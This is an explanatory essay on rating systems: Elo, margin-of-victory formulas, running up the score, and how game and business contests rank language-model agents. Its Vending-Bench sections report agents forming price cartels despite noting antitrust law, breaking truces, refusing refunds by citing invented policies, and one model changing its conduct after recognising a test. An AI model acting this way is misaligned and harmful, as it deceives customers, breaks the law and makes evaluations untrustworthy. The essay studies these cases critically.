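The organisers of the poker competition ranked programs that had all played one another, but a rating formula has to compare players who may never have met, often from only a few games each. Elo's formula does this from results alone. Margins contain more information about strength than results do, so a formula that includes them can reach an accurate rating in fewer games. But it can misjudge players whose margins don't reflect how often they win, and it gives every player a reason to run up the score.

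### How many games the margin saves

Suppose a player's margins against one opponent follow a bell curve with mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. Let the player's strength relative to this opponent be δ = μ/σ. The chance of winning is then Φ(δ), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of δ.

A rater who knows the margins can average them over *n* games and divide by σ. The variance of this estimate is 1/*n*.

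A rater who knows only who won has to work backwards from the win rate, which has a variance of Φ(δ)[1 − Φ(δ)]/*n*. A small change in δ changes the chance of winning by φ(δ) times as much, where φ(δ) is the height of the curve at δ. An error in the win rate therefore becomes an error in δ that is 1/φ(δ) times as large. Over many games, the variance of this second estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi(\delta)\,[1-\Phi(\delta)]}{n\,\varphi(\delta)^2}$$

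Multiplying by *n* gives the number of games the second rater needs for every game the first needs. For equal players, Φ(0) = ½ and φ(0)² = 1/(2π), so the ratio is ¼ × 2π = π/2, or about 1.57. The ratio rises to 2.3 if the player wins 84% of games (δ = 1) and 7.6 if the player wins 97.7% (δ = 2).

Wins and losses give little information about a lopsided pairing because nearly every game has the same result. A player who wins 97.7% of games loses about two in a hundred. The estimated strength would be 2.33 after one loss in a hundred games and 1.88 after three, so it depends heavily on a couple of games. Estimating strength from the margins of a hundred games would give a standard error of 0.1.

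Results alone give no finite estimate of strength for a player or team that has won every game or lost every game. Othello's rating program has this problem with players who lose every game. Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, found three such national football teams among the official matches of 2018 to 2021. Tonga had won all three of its games, Eritrea had lost both and American Samoa had lost all four.

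The advantage is smaller if the rater has to estimate σ from the same games. The variance of the margin-based estimate then rises to (1 + δ²/2)/*n*, and the three ratios become 1.57, 1.5 and 2.5. A rater can usually avoid most of this loss by estimating σ from a whole league.

### When the margin misleads

The calculation assumes that the mean and spread of the margins determine the chance of winning. That assumption fails for Strategy A from the first section, which wins often but narrowly and loses heavily. Its mean margin is −2.8 and its standard deviation is 5.9, so a rater using the bell curve would estimate its chance of winning at about 32%. More games would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. A rater who counted wins would get close to the true 60%.

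The assumption also fails when a leader stops trying to score. A football team that is 2–0 up may defend and rest its best players, so its margins are smaller than its strength would suggest. In ice hockey, late goals can instead inflate the margin, because a team that is losing near the end often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, and the leader then scores into the empty net. Szczecinski (2022), in *G-Elo*, notes that such a goal doesn't necessarily show overwhelming superiority and suggests that raters could reclassify the game as a narrower win.

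### A larger update after a bigger win

The simplest way to put margins into Elo is to multiply the usual update by a number that grows with the margin. World Football Elo, an unofficial rating of national teams, multiplies by 1 for a draw or a one-goal win, 1.5 for a two-goal win and 1.75 for a three-goal win, and adds 0.125 to the multiplier for each further goal. FIFA's official ranking has also used a form of Elo since 2018, but does not count goal difference.

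A team rated 200 points above its opponent on neutral ground has an expected result of 0.76. With *K* = 20, a one-goal win adds 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points, and a three-goal win adds 1.75 times as much, or 8.4. If the weaker team wins by three, it gains 1.75 × 20 × 0.76 = 26.6 points.

The multiplier changes the size of the update but not the expected result, so ratings can drift apart. Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill by redefining what it means to win*, warn that a rating shouldn't over-reward great teams for large wins, since large wins are normal for them. Suppose the favourite wins 76% of its games against this opponent, exactly as its rating predicts, and there are no draws. Its wins are often large and have an average multiplier of 1.5, while its losses are mostly narrow and average 1.1. Its expected change per game is

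$$20 \times (0.76 \times 0.24 \times 1.5 - 0.24 \times 0.76 \times 1.1) \approx +1.5$$

although its rating was already correct. The gap stops growing at about 254 points, where the formula predicts an 81% win rate for a team that still wins 76%.

### Predicting the margin itself

The other approach is to predict the margin from the difference in ratings, then adjust the ratings according to how far the actual margin was from the prediction.

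Szczecinski's G-Elo does this with a few categories of margin. One version for English Premier League football has five, and gives each a score *s* that replaces Elo's 0, ½ and 1. For the home team, losing by two or more goals scores 0, losing by one 0.22, drawing 0.5, winning by one 0.78 and winning by two or more 1. The probability of category *h* is proportional to

$$10^{\,a_h + 2 s_h z/\sigma}$$

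where *z* is the home team's rating lead, including an allowance for playing at home, and σ is now the scale of the ratings. The constants *a* reflect how common each category is, and in the same order they are 0, 0.01, 0.16, 0.01 and 0. Szczecinski calculated the constants and scores from how often each category occurred in five earlier seasons.

With a scale of 400, playing at home is worth 60 rating points. If the home team is rated 140 points higher, *z* is 200, and the five expressions come to 1, 1.70, 4.57, 6.17 and 10. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 4%, 7%, 20%, 26% and 43%, so the expected score is 0.745. The home team's rating then changes by 40 × (*s* − 0.745). A one-goal win adds 1.4 points and any larger win adds 10.2.

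Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, give a general method for deriving such updates from a probability model. In their example for margins, each side's goals follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. If a team leads by *D* rating points, the two averages are *e*<sup>*aD*</sup> and *e*<sup>−*aD*</sup>, where *a* sets the scale. After a game with margin *m*, the team's rating changes by

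$$k\left[m - \left(e^{aD} - e^{-aD}\right)\right]$$

where *k* sets the size of the updates. With *a* = 0.0025 and a 200-point lead, the expected margin is 1.04 goals. If *k* is 10, a three-goal win adds 19.6 points.

The following table compares the favourite's updates in the three examples. Each formula has its own scale and step size, so only the pattern within a column matters.

| Favourite's result | World Football Elo | G-Elo | Score-driven |
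|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 6 | +10.2 | +10.2 | +49.6 |
| Wins by 3 | +8.4 | +10.2 | +19.6 |
| Wins by 1 | +4.8 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Draws | −5.2 | −9.8 | −10.4 |
| Loses by 1 | −15.2 | −21.0 | −20.4 |

In the last column, the favourite loses points for winning by one goal, because the model predicted a slightly larger margin. The same can happen in G-Elo. If the home team is rated 240 points higher instead of 140, its expected score is 0.826, and it loses 1.8 points for a one-goal win.

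Such a rule prevents the drift caused by multipliers, though it may look unfair. Holý and Černý prove that if the ratings and the model of the margin are correct, the expected update is zero for every player, whatever the opponent's rating. If the model is wrong because strong teams regularly stop attacking at 2–0, those teams will fall short of their predicted margins and lose rating points while they keep winning.

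Moreland and Superdock redefine a win as winning by more than *n* points. For each value of *n*, they keep separate Elo ratings, one for a team that has to overcome the *n*-point handicap and one for a team that benefits from it. Together, the ratings give the chance of every possible margin, much as the Go network with 41 values of komi did, so they don't have to choose a distribution for the margin.

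### Whether margins improve predictions

Szczecinski and Roatis tested several formulas on 2,964 international football matches. They fitted the ratings to all the matches but one, predicted that match, and repeated this for every match. They scored each formula by its average *log-score*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so lower is better. The last column converts this average back into a typical probability.

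| Formula | Log-score | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Elo, all games weighted equally | 0.948 | 38.8% |
| With home advantage | 0.918 | 39.9% |
| With a realistic share of draws as well | 0.860 | 42.3% |
| Also weighting draws differently from wins | 0.857 | 42.4% |
| Also separating one-goal wins from larger ones | 0.854 | 42.6% |
| Also separating margins up to six goals | 0.852 | 42.7% |
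| Poisson model of the goal difference | 0.845 | 43.0% |

Home advantage and draws mattered far more than margins. Adding weights for the margin improved the log-score by 0.008, but 0.003 of that came from weighting draws differently from wins, which uses no information about the margin. The Poisson model did even better, but Szczecinski and Roatis doubted that its small gain justified the added complexity.

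World Football Elo's multipliers did not improve plain Elo, which had a log-score of 0.949 with them and 0.948 without. The multipliers that best fitted the data were quite different: 0.3 for a one-goal win, 0.7 for a three-goal win and 3 for a win by six or more, compared with 1 for a draw. Based on these games, a one-goal win should therefore move the ratings less than a draw.

These gains are much smaller than the efficiency calculation might suggest, partly because the calculation concerns how quickly a rater can learn the teams' strengths, and even a rater who knew them exactly couldn't predict most football matches with confidence. Football margins are also coarse. In 59% of these games the difference was zero or one goal, so the margin added little information beyond the result.

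Margins should help most when teams play rarely. The 210 national teams averaged only about 28 games each in more than three years. In *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, Szczecinski (2026) examines six years of FIFA's ranking and finds that most teams' ratings had still not settled. But he observes that none of the many proposed alternatives has displaced plain Elo, which is simpler and easier to explain.

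#### American football and tennis

Szczecinski tested G-Elo on the second half of each of five later seasons in two leagues. With seven categories of margin, the log-score for the Premier League improved from 0.974 to 0.968, but the share of correct predictions fell from 54.4% to 53.9%. For the National Football League (NFL), where draws are very rare and margins vary more, the log-score improved from 0.630 to 0.622 and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.8% to 66.6%. That rise is 18 more correct predictions in 640 games, and some of it could be luck.

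Moreland and Superdock compared their predicted NFL margins with Las Vegas betting lines. In the years they could compare, their average error was similar to that of the betting lines but slightly larger. This is a good result for a formula that doesn't account for injuries or the weather. But they didn't compare the formula with ordinary Elo, so the result doesn't show how much the margins improved predictions of who would win.

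The statistician Stephanie Kovalchik combines both measures in her tennis ratings, which she describes in *Player Ratings Tables Go Live!* (2019). Her update is

$$K_1(\text{margin} - \text{expected margin}) + K_2(\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ determine how much each part counts. The second part matters in tennis because a player can win a match with a negative margin. In the 2019 Wimbledon final, Novak Djokovic beat Roger Federer 7–6, 1–6, 7–6, 4–6, 13–12, although he won only 32 games to Federer's 36.

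Kovalchik tested five measures of margin on men's tennis tour matches from 2016 to 2018. Four of them predicted results better than standard Elo, and one of these, the difference in games won, did well at every level of tournament. The fifth, the difference in sets won, did not beat standard Elo. The player who wins more sets always wins the match, so this measure mostly counts the result twice and makes the predictions too confident.

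### Running up the score

All these tests use games in which the players had little or no reason to care about the rating formula. When prizes depend on a ranking that counts margins, teams have a reason to keep scoring against a beaten opponent. The extra points are then weaker evidence of strength.

American college football faced this problem with the Bowl Championship Series (BCS), which chose the two teams for the national title game partly by averaging several computer ratings. In 2001 the BCS reduced the importance of margin and dropped two of the ratings. In a statement on Clemson University's athletics site, Clemson Tigers, it cited concern about "excessive margin of victory adversely influencing the computer rankings". The Associated Press' *Dunkel, N.Y. Times dropped from computer formula* reported that coaches had worried about margins throughout the system's first three years.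 Under the revised formula, Miami would have played in the previous title game instead of Florida State. The BCS had also added a bonus for beating highly ranked teams, so the reduced importance of margin may not account for the whole change.

A year later the BCS removed margin altogether. "The coaches didn't want it and the athletic directors didn't want it," the BCS coordinator Mike Tranghese said, according to UPI (2002). A more immediate complaint, according to CBS Sports' *The BCS Era*, was that margins had hurt Oregon in 2001, when it was ranked second but missed the title game.

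Two of the computer raters, Herman Matthews and David Rothman, refused to remove margin of victory and left the BCS. Peter Wolfe removed it from his ratings, and Jeff Sagarin made a separate version without it for the BCS. With separate versions, a rater can use margins to make predictions while a ranking based on wins and losses is used to decide who plays for the title.

Roanoke College's *Ratings 10/19/02* (2002), a commentary by a college football rater, explains the objection that punishing a team for not winning by enough encourages coaches to run up the score. Virginia Tech had just fallen sharply in the rater's own list after a difficult win over Rutgers.

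The statements show that officials and coaches worried about running up the score, but they are weak evidence that teams did it to improve their ratings. *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula* (Rosenblatt, 2002) says the change was meant to end the "possibility" of teams doing so. Even a 60-point win wouldn't prove the motive, since it could also impress voters in the polls that counted towards the same standings. A better test would compare how much teams scored when they had a safe lead, before and after the rule change. If contenders for the title game reduced their scoring with a safe lead more than other teams did, the ratings had probably influenced them.

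The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) introduced its NET ranking in 2018 to help choose teams for the national college basketball tournament. The ranking counted at most 10 points of margin per game, to discourage running up the score. In 2020 the NCAA removed margin as a separate component. It kept net efficiency, the difference between points scored and points allowed per possession, adjusted for the opposition, so winning by more still helps a team.

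### What a cap keeps

Supporters of margins can reply that most of the useful information is in the first few points. In the bell curve example, the rater could record margins only up to one standard deviation and count larger wins and losses as "at least that much". The table gives the number of games the rater would then need to match the precision of 100 games with full margins.

| Stronger player's win rate | Full margin | Capped margin | Result only |
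|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 107 | 157 |
| 84% | 100 | 123 | 228 |
| 97.7% | 100 | 213 | 763 |

Capping the margin adds almost nothing to the number of games needed to rate equal players. It adds more in a mismatch, where most games end above the cap, but the rater still needs far fewer games than with results alone.

The international football data support the same conclusion. Counting margins improved the log-score by 0.005 over giving draws a separate weight alone, and distinguishing only between one-goal wins and larger ones accounted for 0.003 of that improvement.

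A cap removes the reward for a rout but still leaves a reward for extending a small lead. In the worked example for G-Elo, a team gains 1.4 points for winning 1–0 and 10.2 for winning 2–0, but loses 9.8 for drawing 1–1. A team that is 1–0 up near the end and cares only about its rating should therefore attack if it is more than about 1.3 times as likely to score the next goal as to concede it. Under ordinary Elo, a second goal would help only by protecting against an equaliser. A curve that flattens gradually, like KataGo's, avoids a large jump at any one goal but still gives the leader some reason to take risks.

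### Rating players by their moves

Results and margins both summarise a game after it ends. In games such as Go, a strong program can instead evaluate every move.

If the program's judgement were perfect, Black's final margin would equal the margin under perfect play, plus the points White lost through mistakes, minus the points Black lost. Two experts who lose 10 and 17 points in a game therefore finish with the same margin as two beginners who lose 200 and 207. To tell these games apart, a rater must either judge the moves or know the opponent's rating.

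In *Strength Estimation in the Game of Go*, Neubauer (2024) trained a neural network to estimate a player's rating from up to 500 recent moves, about four games' worth. For each move, the model uses the move itself and the KataGo network's internal representation of the position. He compared how well the model and Glicko-2, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, predicted the winners of games on the Online Go Server. The log-scores have the same meaning as before.

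| Method | Correct, typical games | Log-score | Correct, players with few games | Log-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glicko-2 | 69.1% | 0.58 | 64.4% | 0.64 |
| Neubauer's full model | 68.8% | 0.58 | 73.7% | 0.55 |
| Points lost per move | 58.5% | 1.18 | 64.4% | 2.03 |

The full model and Glicko-2 were about equally accurate overall. But when both players had at most four recent games, the full model was much better, because it could learn from hundreds of moves while Glicko-2 had only a few game results.

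In typical games, predicting the winner from points lost per move was less accurate than always picking White, who won 61.9% of those games. The predictions were also far too confident. One difficulty is that a simple count treats even sensible slack moves as mistakes. Neubauer says we can't always know whether a player should prefer points or winning chances, since a program can only estimate both.

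Even the full model depends on game results, because Neubauer trained it partly to reproduce the Glicko-2 ratings that players later reached. It is also biased towards KataGo's style. Users who submitted games by other strong programs found that the model rated those programs too low when they preferred different moves from KataGo's. It also rarely gave anyone the highest ratings.

That bias would matter more if prizes depended on the rating. Players could raise their rating by choosing the moves KataGo would play, even when a different move would be more likely to beat the opponent. In the earlier example of a trap in a lost position, a rating that penalised the trap for losing points would score the quiet move higher, even though the quiet move never wins.

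## Language-model agents: what today's game contests reward

The programs in the earlier cases each learned a single game from its outcomes. Contests between language models instead use general-purpose models that companies have trained to write text and use software. The contest's organisers describe the task to the model in a written instruction, called a *prompt*. The prompt takes the place of a training objective, because it is usually the model's only information about what to maximise. The organisers choose the evaluation measure separately, and it doesn't always match the prompt.

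### Chess and poker

Chess leaves little room for a mismatch, because a game has a result but no margin. Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, hosts chess between language models in its Game Arena. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the public exhibition uses a tournament format, but the leaderboard is based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Both count wins, but the leaderboard is far more reliable. A model with a 60% chance of winning each match would win a three-round knockout only about 22% of the time (0.6³). Over 100 matches against a single rival, it would finish ahead about 97% of the time.

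In early 2026 Kaggle added heads-up no-limit hold'em, which Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) presents as a test of risk management. Anyone ranking poker programs has to decide how much a huge win should count, as the organisers of the older competitions found. Softmax, which runs poker games for language models, uses duplicate deals and equal stacks. It converts each player's net chips into a share between 0 and 1 so that several kinds of poker fit on one Elo ladder. A share can't exceed 1, which limits what a player can gain from one very weak opponent.

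PokerBattle.ai ranked nine models by their final bankrolls after a week of play. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that OpenAI's o3 came first with $136,691, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $133,641 and Grok with $128,796, while Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000. The top three made $99,128 between them, almost as much as Llama lost. The ranking may therefore have depended on who won the most from Llama, although final bankrolls don't show who won chips from whom. The gap between first and second was only 80 cents a hand over 3,799 hands, which is weak evidence that o3 was the better player.

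### Vending-Bench: a year's profit

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can run a simulated vending machine for a year. Each agent starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates, sets prices and deals with complaints. The prompt tells the agent to maximise its profits and bank balance, and adds, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". The leaderboard shows the average final balance over several runs, so in the solo version agents are scored on the measure named in the prompt.

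Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the scores of three new models. With these added to the existing leaderboard, the leaders as of 24 September 2026 are as follows.

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
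| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |

Even here, the ranking can depend on which average the organisers use. The leaderboard offers both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean, which gives less credit to large but uneven profits. A model that makes $4,000 in one run and $16,000 in another has an arithmetic mean of $10,000 and a geometric mean of $8,000. A model that makes $9,000 in both runs averages $9,000 by either measure, so it ranks higher only on the geometric mean. The instruction to maximise the balance doesn't specify how much risk the agent should take.

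Running a simulated year costs $810 in fees for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting these real dollars from the simulated ones leaves Astra first, but its lead shrinks from $1,087 to $381, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

An agent may also doubt that the prompt describes its real situation. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its low rank may therefore reflect suspicion as much as a lack of business ability.

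### The Arena: told to outlast rivals, scored on money

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs describes all scoring as individual, so each agent's score is its own balance. But the prompt has also included a warning that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating", according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An agent that takes this warning seriously should care about its rank, and would accept a lower balance if its rivals' balances fell further.

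The September post reports four Arena games among the three new models. The table adds each model's average lead over its two rivals, which extends the margin of victory to three players.

| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Lead over rivals' average | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | +$2,518 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −$1,136 | 0 or 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −$1,382 | 0 or 1 |

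Sol leads on every measure. Opus is second on Arena balance, $164 ahead of Grok, but whichever of the two won the fourth game has more wins. If Grok won it, ranking by wins instead of balance would put Grok second and Opus third.

Ranking by margin can't change the order here. If an agent has balance *b* and the three balances add up to *T*, its lead over the other two is

$$b - \frac{T-b}{2} = \frac{3b - T}{2}$$

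Since *T* is the same for everyone, the agent with the highest balance also has the largest lead whenever the same agents play in every game. The two measures can still reward different conduct. For example, an agent that spends $100 to cost each rival $500 lowers its balance but increases its lead.

Solo scores are a poor guide to which agent will win when agents compete against each other. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the solo leaderboard, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won that month's Arena round with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about $3,200.

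### When both players can gain

In Go, every point Black gains is a point White loses, but the total that competing vending machines make can rise or fall with the prices they set. In the September games, the three models together made $26,554 on average, 22% less than the sum of their solo balances.

Suppose two agents run machines that stand side by side. If both charge high prices, each makes $8,000 in a year, and if both charge low prices, each makes $5,000. If only one cuts its prices, it makes $9,000 and the other makes $3,000. Compared with both charging low prices, an agreement to keep prices high is worth $3,000 to an agent that maximises its own earnings, but nothing to an agent that aims only to finish ahead, because the margin is zero either way. The second agent should sign the agreement and then cut its prices, since it finishes $6,000 ahead if the other agent keeps its prices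 high.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous around 1980 by inviting people to submit programs to play it repeatedly. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points, and the winner was *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

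Tit for tat can never win a match. It defects only after its opponent has defected, so it can never get the 5-point reward more often than its opponent. No opponent can get 5 points against a program that always defects, so that program can never lose a match. The table below shows a small tournament in which four programs play one another for 200 rounds. *Grudger* cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. *Tit for two tats* defects only after two defections in a row.

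| Program | Own score | Matches won | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1,399 | 0 | −5 |
| Grudger | 1,399 | 0 | −5 |
| Tit for two tats | 1,398 | 0 | −10 |
| Always defect | 616 | 3 | +20 |

The three patient programs each score 600 points in every match against one another. Always defect wins all its matches, by 5 or 10 points, but scores less than half as many points overall as any other program. Ranking the programs by wins or by margin would therefore put the lowest-scoring one first.

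Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found the same split when they reran Axelrod's tournament with additional strategies in 2012. A generous strategy called ZDGTFT-2 had the highest total score, while always defecting won the most matches, followed by a strategy called Extort-2. Both of the newer strategies can hold the two players' long-run average scores to a fixed relationship, whatever the opponent does. If *X* is the strategy's average and *Y* the opponent's, the relationships are

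$$\text{Extort-2: } X - 1 = 2(Y - 1) \qquad\qquad \text{ZDGTFT-2: } X - 3 = 2(Y - 3)$$

Extort-2 scores above the 1 point for mutual defection by twice as much as its opponent does. Against a program that always cooperates, it averages 3.5 points and its opponent averages 2.25. When it plays a copy of itself, each player's gain can be twice the other's only if both gains are zero, so both get 1 point. ZDGTFT-2 instead falls short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation by twice as much as its opponent does, so it never finishes ahead of an opponent in the long run. It did best overall because its opponents cooperated so much.

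Counting wins can work better than counting points. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) gives a zero-sum example. Four strategies beat one another in a cycle, some by very large amounts, while a fifth, X, beats all four by a tiny amount. The training method repeatedly adds whichever strategy does best against a weighted mix of those already found. If "best" means the highest average payoff, the method finds the first four strategies and stops without finding X, because a huge win over one of them is worth more than X's four small ones. When Muller and colleagues instead scored each candidate by the share of the mix it would beat, the method still added those four first, but then added X.

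The right measure depends on what the points are for. A business that earns $8,000 while another also earns $8,000 has done better than one that earns $5,000 while another earns $4,000, but counting wins would rank the second business higher. In a two-player zero-sum contest, a large payoff may only show that one opponent had a weakness.

### Price-fixing and broken truces

Some agents in these simulations behaved roughly as their incentives suggest. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It had noted at one point that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model also broke 11 truces, compared with two by GPT and one by Kimi. Forming cartels makes sense for an agent scored on its balance, as does betraying them for one that has to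 outlast its rivals. But betrayal can also increase short-run profit for an agent scored only on money, so the threat of shutdown may not have caused the broken truces.

The most collusive agent did not always make the most money. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in five Arena games, and it finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted such offers, and Claude Opus 4.8, which did. GPT-6 Astra reached the top of the solo leaderboard without ever lying, according to Andon Labs. Lying to suppliers may help an agent that negotiates badly, but these results don't suggest that a high score requires it.

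Within a single contest, a leaderboard can influence an agent only if the agent knows about it, either from the prompt or from what the model has read about the contest. Comparing different prompts and different models is therefore the useful way to tell how much of this conduct comes from the scoring and how much from the prompt.

There is little evidence on the effect of prompts. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran 20 models in vending simulations with Andon Labs and told them to maximise profits. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that they neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it. Agents refused refunds by citing policies that didn't exist, and three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed when one caught another undercutting the agreed prices. Language-model bidders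 in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* also formed cartels without any suggestion in the prompt. An instruction to make money is apparently enough to produce this behaviour. It would be easy to test how many agents would stop if the prompt simply prohibited price-fixing.

The way agents handled refunds in the Harvard simulations looks more like an effect of the scoring. The agents paid a fee for the text they generated, so thinking reduced their profits. In their reasoning logs, they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. Without the fee, they would have had less reason to do this, though refusing refunds would still have saved them money.

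There is better evidence that the model matters. Claude Opus 5.5 and its predecessor both played Vending-Bench Arena for money. The predecessor colluded in every game, whereas Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The most likely explanation is a change in how Anthropic trained the model, although different opponents may have contributed.

Opus 5.5 also made about $1,900 less than Opus 5 in the solo test, where an agent has no rivals to collude with, so giving up cartels can't explain that drop. The earlier Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than the models before it and also scored worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that, at least at the highest reasoning setting, the model scored worse because it used about five times as much text to reason and so had to compress its memory of earlier events more than twice as often.

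### Real businesses and the value of doing nothing

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs moved from simulated money to real money with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each ran five businesses of their own invention and competed to make the most profit. Each business started with $1,000. The rules banned human help and unsolicited messages to potential customers, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The instruction matches the ranking because both concern profit.

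| Model | Profit of each business | Average profit | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | 1 |

Astra won without selling anything. Ranking by sales would put Claude first, Gemini second and Astra last. Ranking by wins between pairs of businesses would keep the official order of Astra, Claude and Gemini. When each Astra business is compared with each Claude business, Astra's lost less in 21 of the 25 pairs. Claude's lost less than Gemini's in 18 of 25.

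新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' comment that Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice. The conclusion was right for this contest, because a business that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen companies.

That is a weakness of the contest more than of Astra. Over 77 hours, a new business pays for a website and advertising before it has had much time to find customers, so the measure favours whoever invests least. Over a year, Claude's eleven sales might be the better sign of a business that could work, but they might also reflect overspending, since its funeral-programme business made two sales and lost $503. If Andon Labs had instead rewarded only the single most profitable business, each model would have had a reason to gamble on all five, because four failures would not have lowered its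 ranking.

### Win rates between written answers

In most comparisons of language models, a person or another model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, with no game involved. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer. Developers also train models on these choices, which they call preference data.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in this kind of data. They set two conditions. If there is only one question, with one answer from the model and one from its competitor, the score must be higher when judges are more likely to prefer the model's answer. And when there are many questions and answers, each must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that a score meets both conditions only if it has the form

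$$\text{score} = \text{average of } h(p)$$

where *p* is the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the competitor's, and *h* is any function that rises with *p*. If *h*(*p*) = *p*, the score is the ordinary win rate.

The proof rules out some popular measures, such as a model's accuracy at ranking answers that it would rarely write itself. But it still allows a family of scores that can rank models differently. Suppose judges prefer model X's answer 60% of the time on each of two questions, while model Y's figures are 99% and 15%. X leads on ordinary win rate, 60% to 57%. If *h* is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), Y leads because it averages 1.43 and X averages 0.41. The choice of *h* matters in the same way as the choice of utility function in a game of chance.

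Zhang and Ranganath show that the best possible model is the same for every *h* under the common assumption that each answer has a single quality number and the difference between two answers' numbers determines *p*. As with perfect margin play in a deterministic game, this doesn't help much in ranking models that are far from perfect.

A more practical objection is that *p* measures how many judges prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. Ninety-nine judges in a hundred might choose one answer because the other has a spelling mistake, or because the other recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The record of who won is the same in both cases, just as it is for a half-point win at Go and a rout.

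Some leaderboards therefore also record how strong each preference is. Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, lets the judge call an answer slightly better or much better, and its scoring code counts "much better" as three wins. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns data that record only the preferred answer.

They also have to decide how much it should count. Suppose a model wins 55 comparisons, all slightly, and loses 45, 10 of them by a lot. Its win rate is 55%, but if strong verdicts count three times, it has 55 wins and 35 + 30 = 65 losses, or about 46%. The two sides would be level if a strong verdict counted twice. The factor of three is another exchange rate between winning and margin, like the bonus of *W* points per win, and it may be harder to justify than a points margin because two judges can mean different things by "much better". Some extra weight seems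 clearly right for a medical adviser, whose worst answers matter most, but plain wins may be enough for a writing assistant.

Zhang and Ranganath also compared ways of training on preferences. Methods that directly maximise a form of win rate have theoretical advantages, but they did worse in practice than the theory suggests because they are hard to train well. How well a method optimised its objective predicted performance better than choices about the objective itself. Leela Zero Score was probably also hard to train well.
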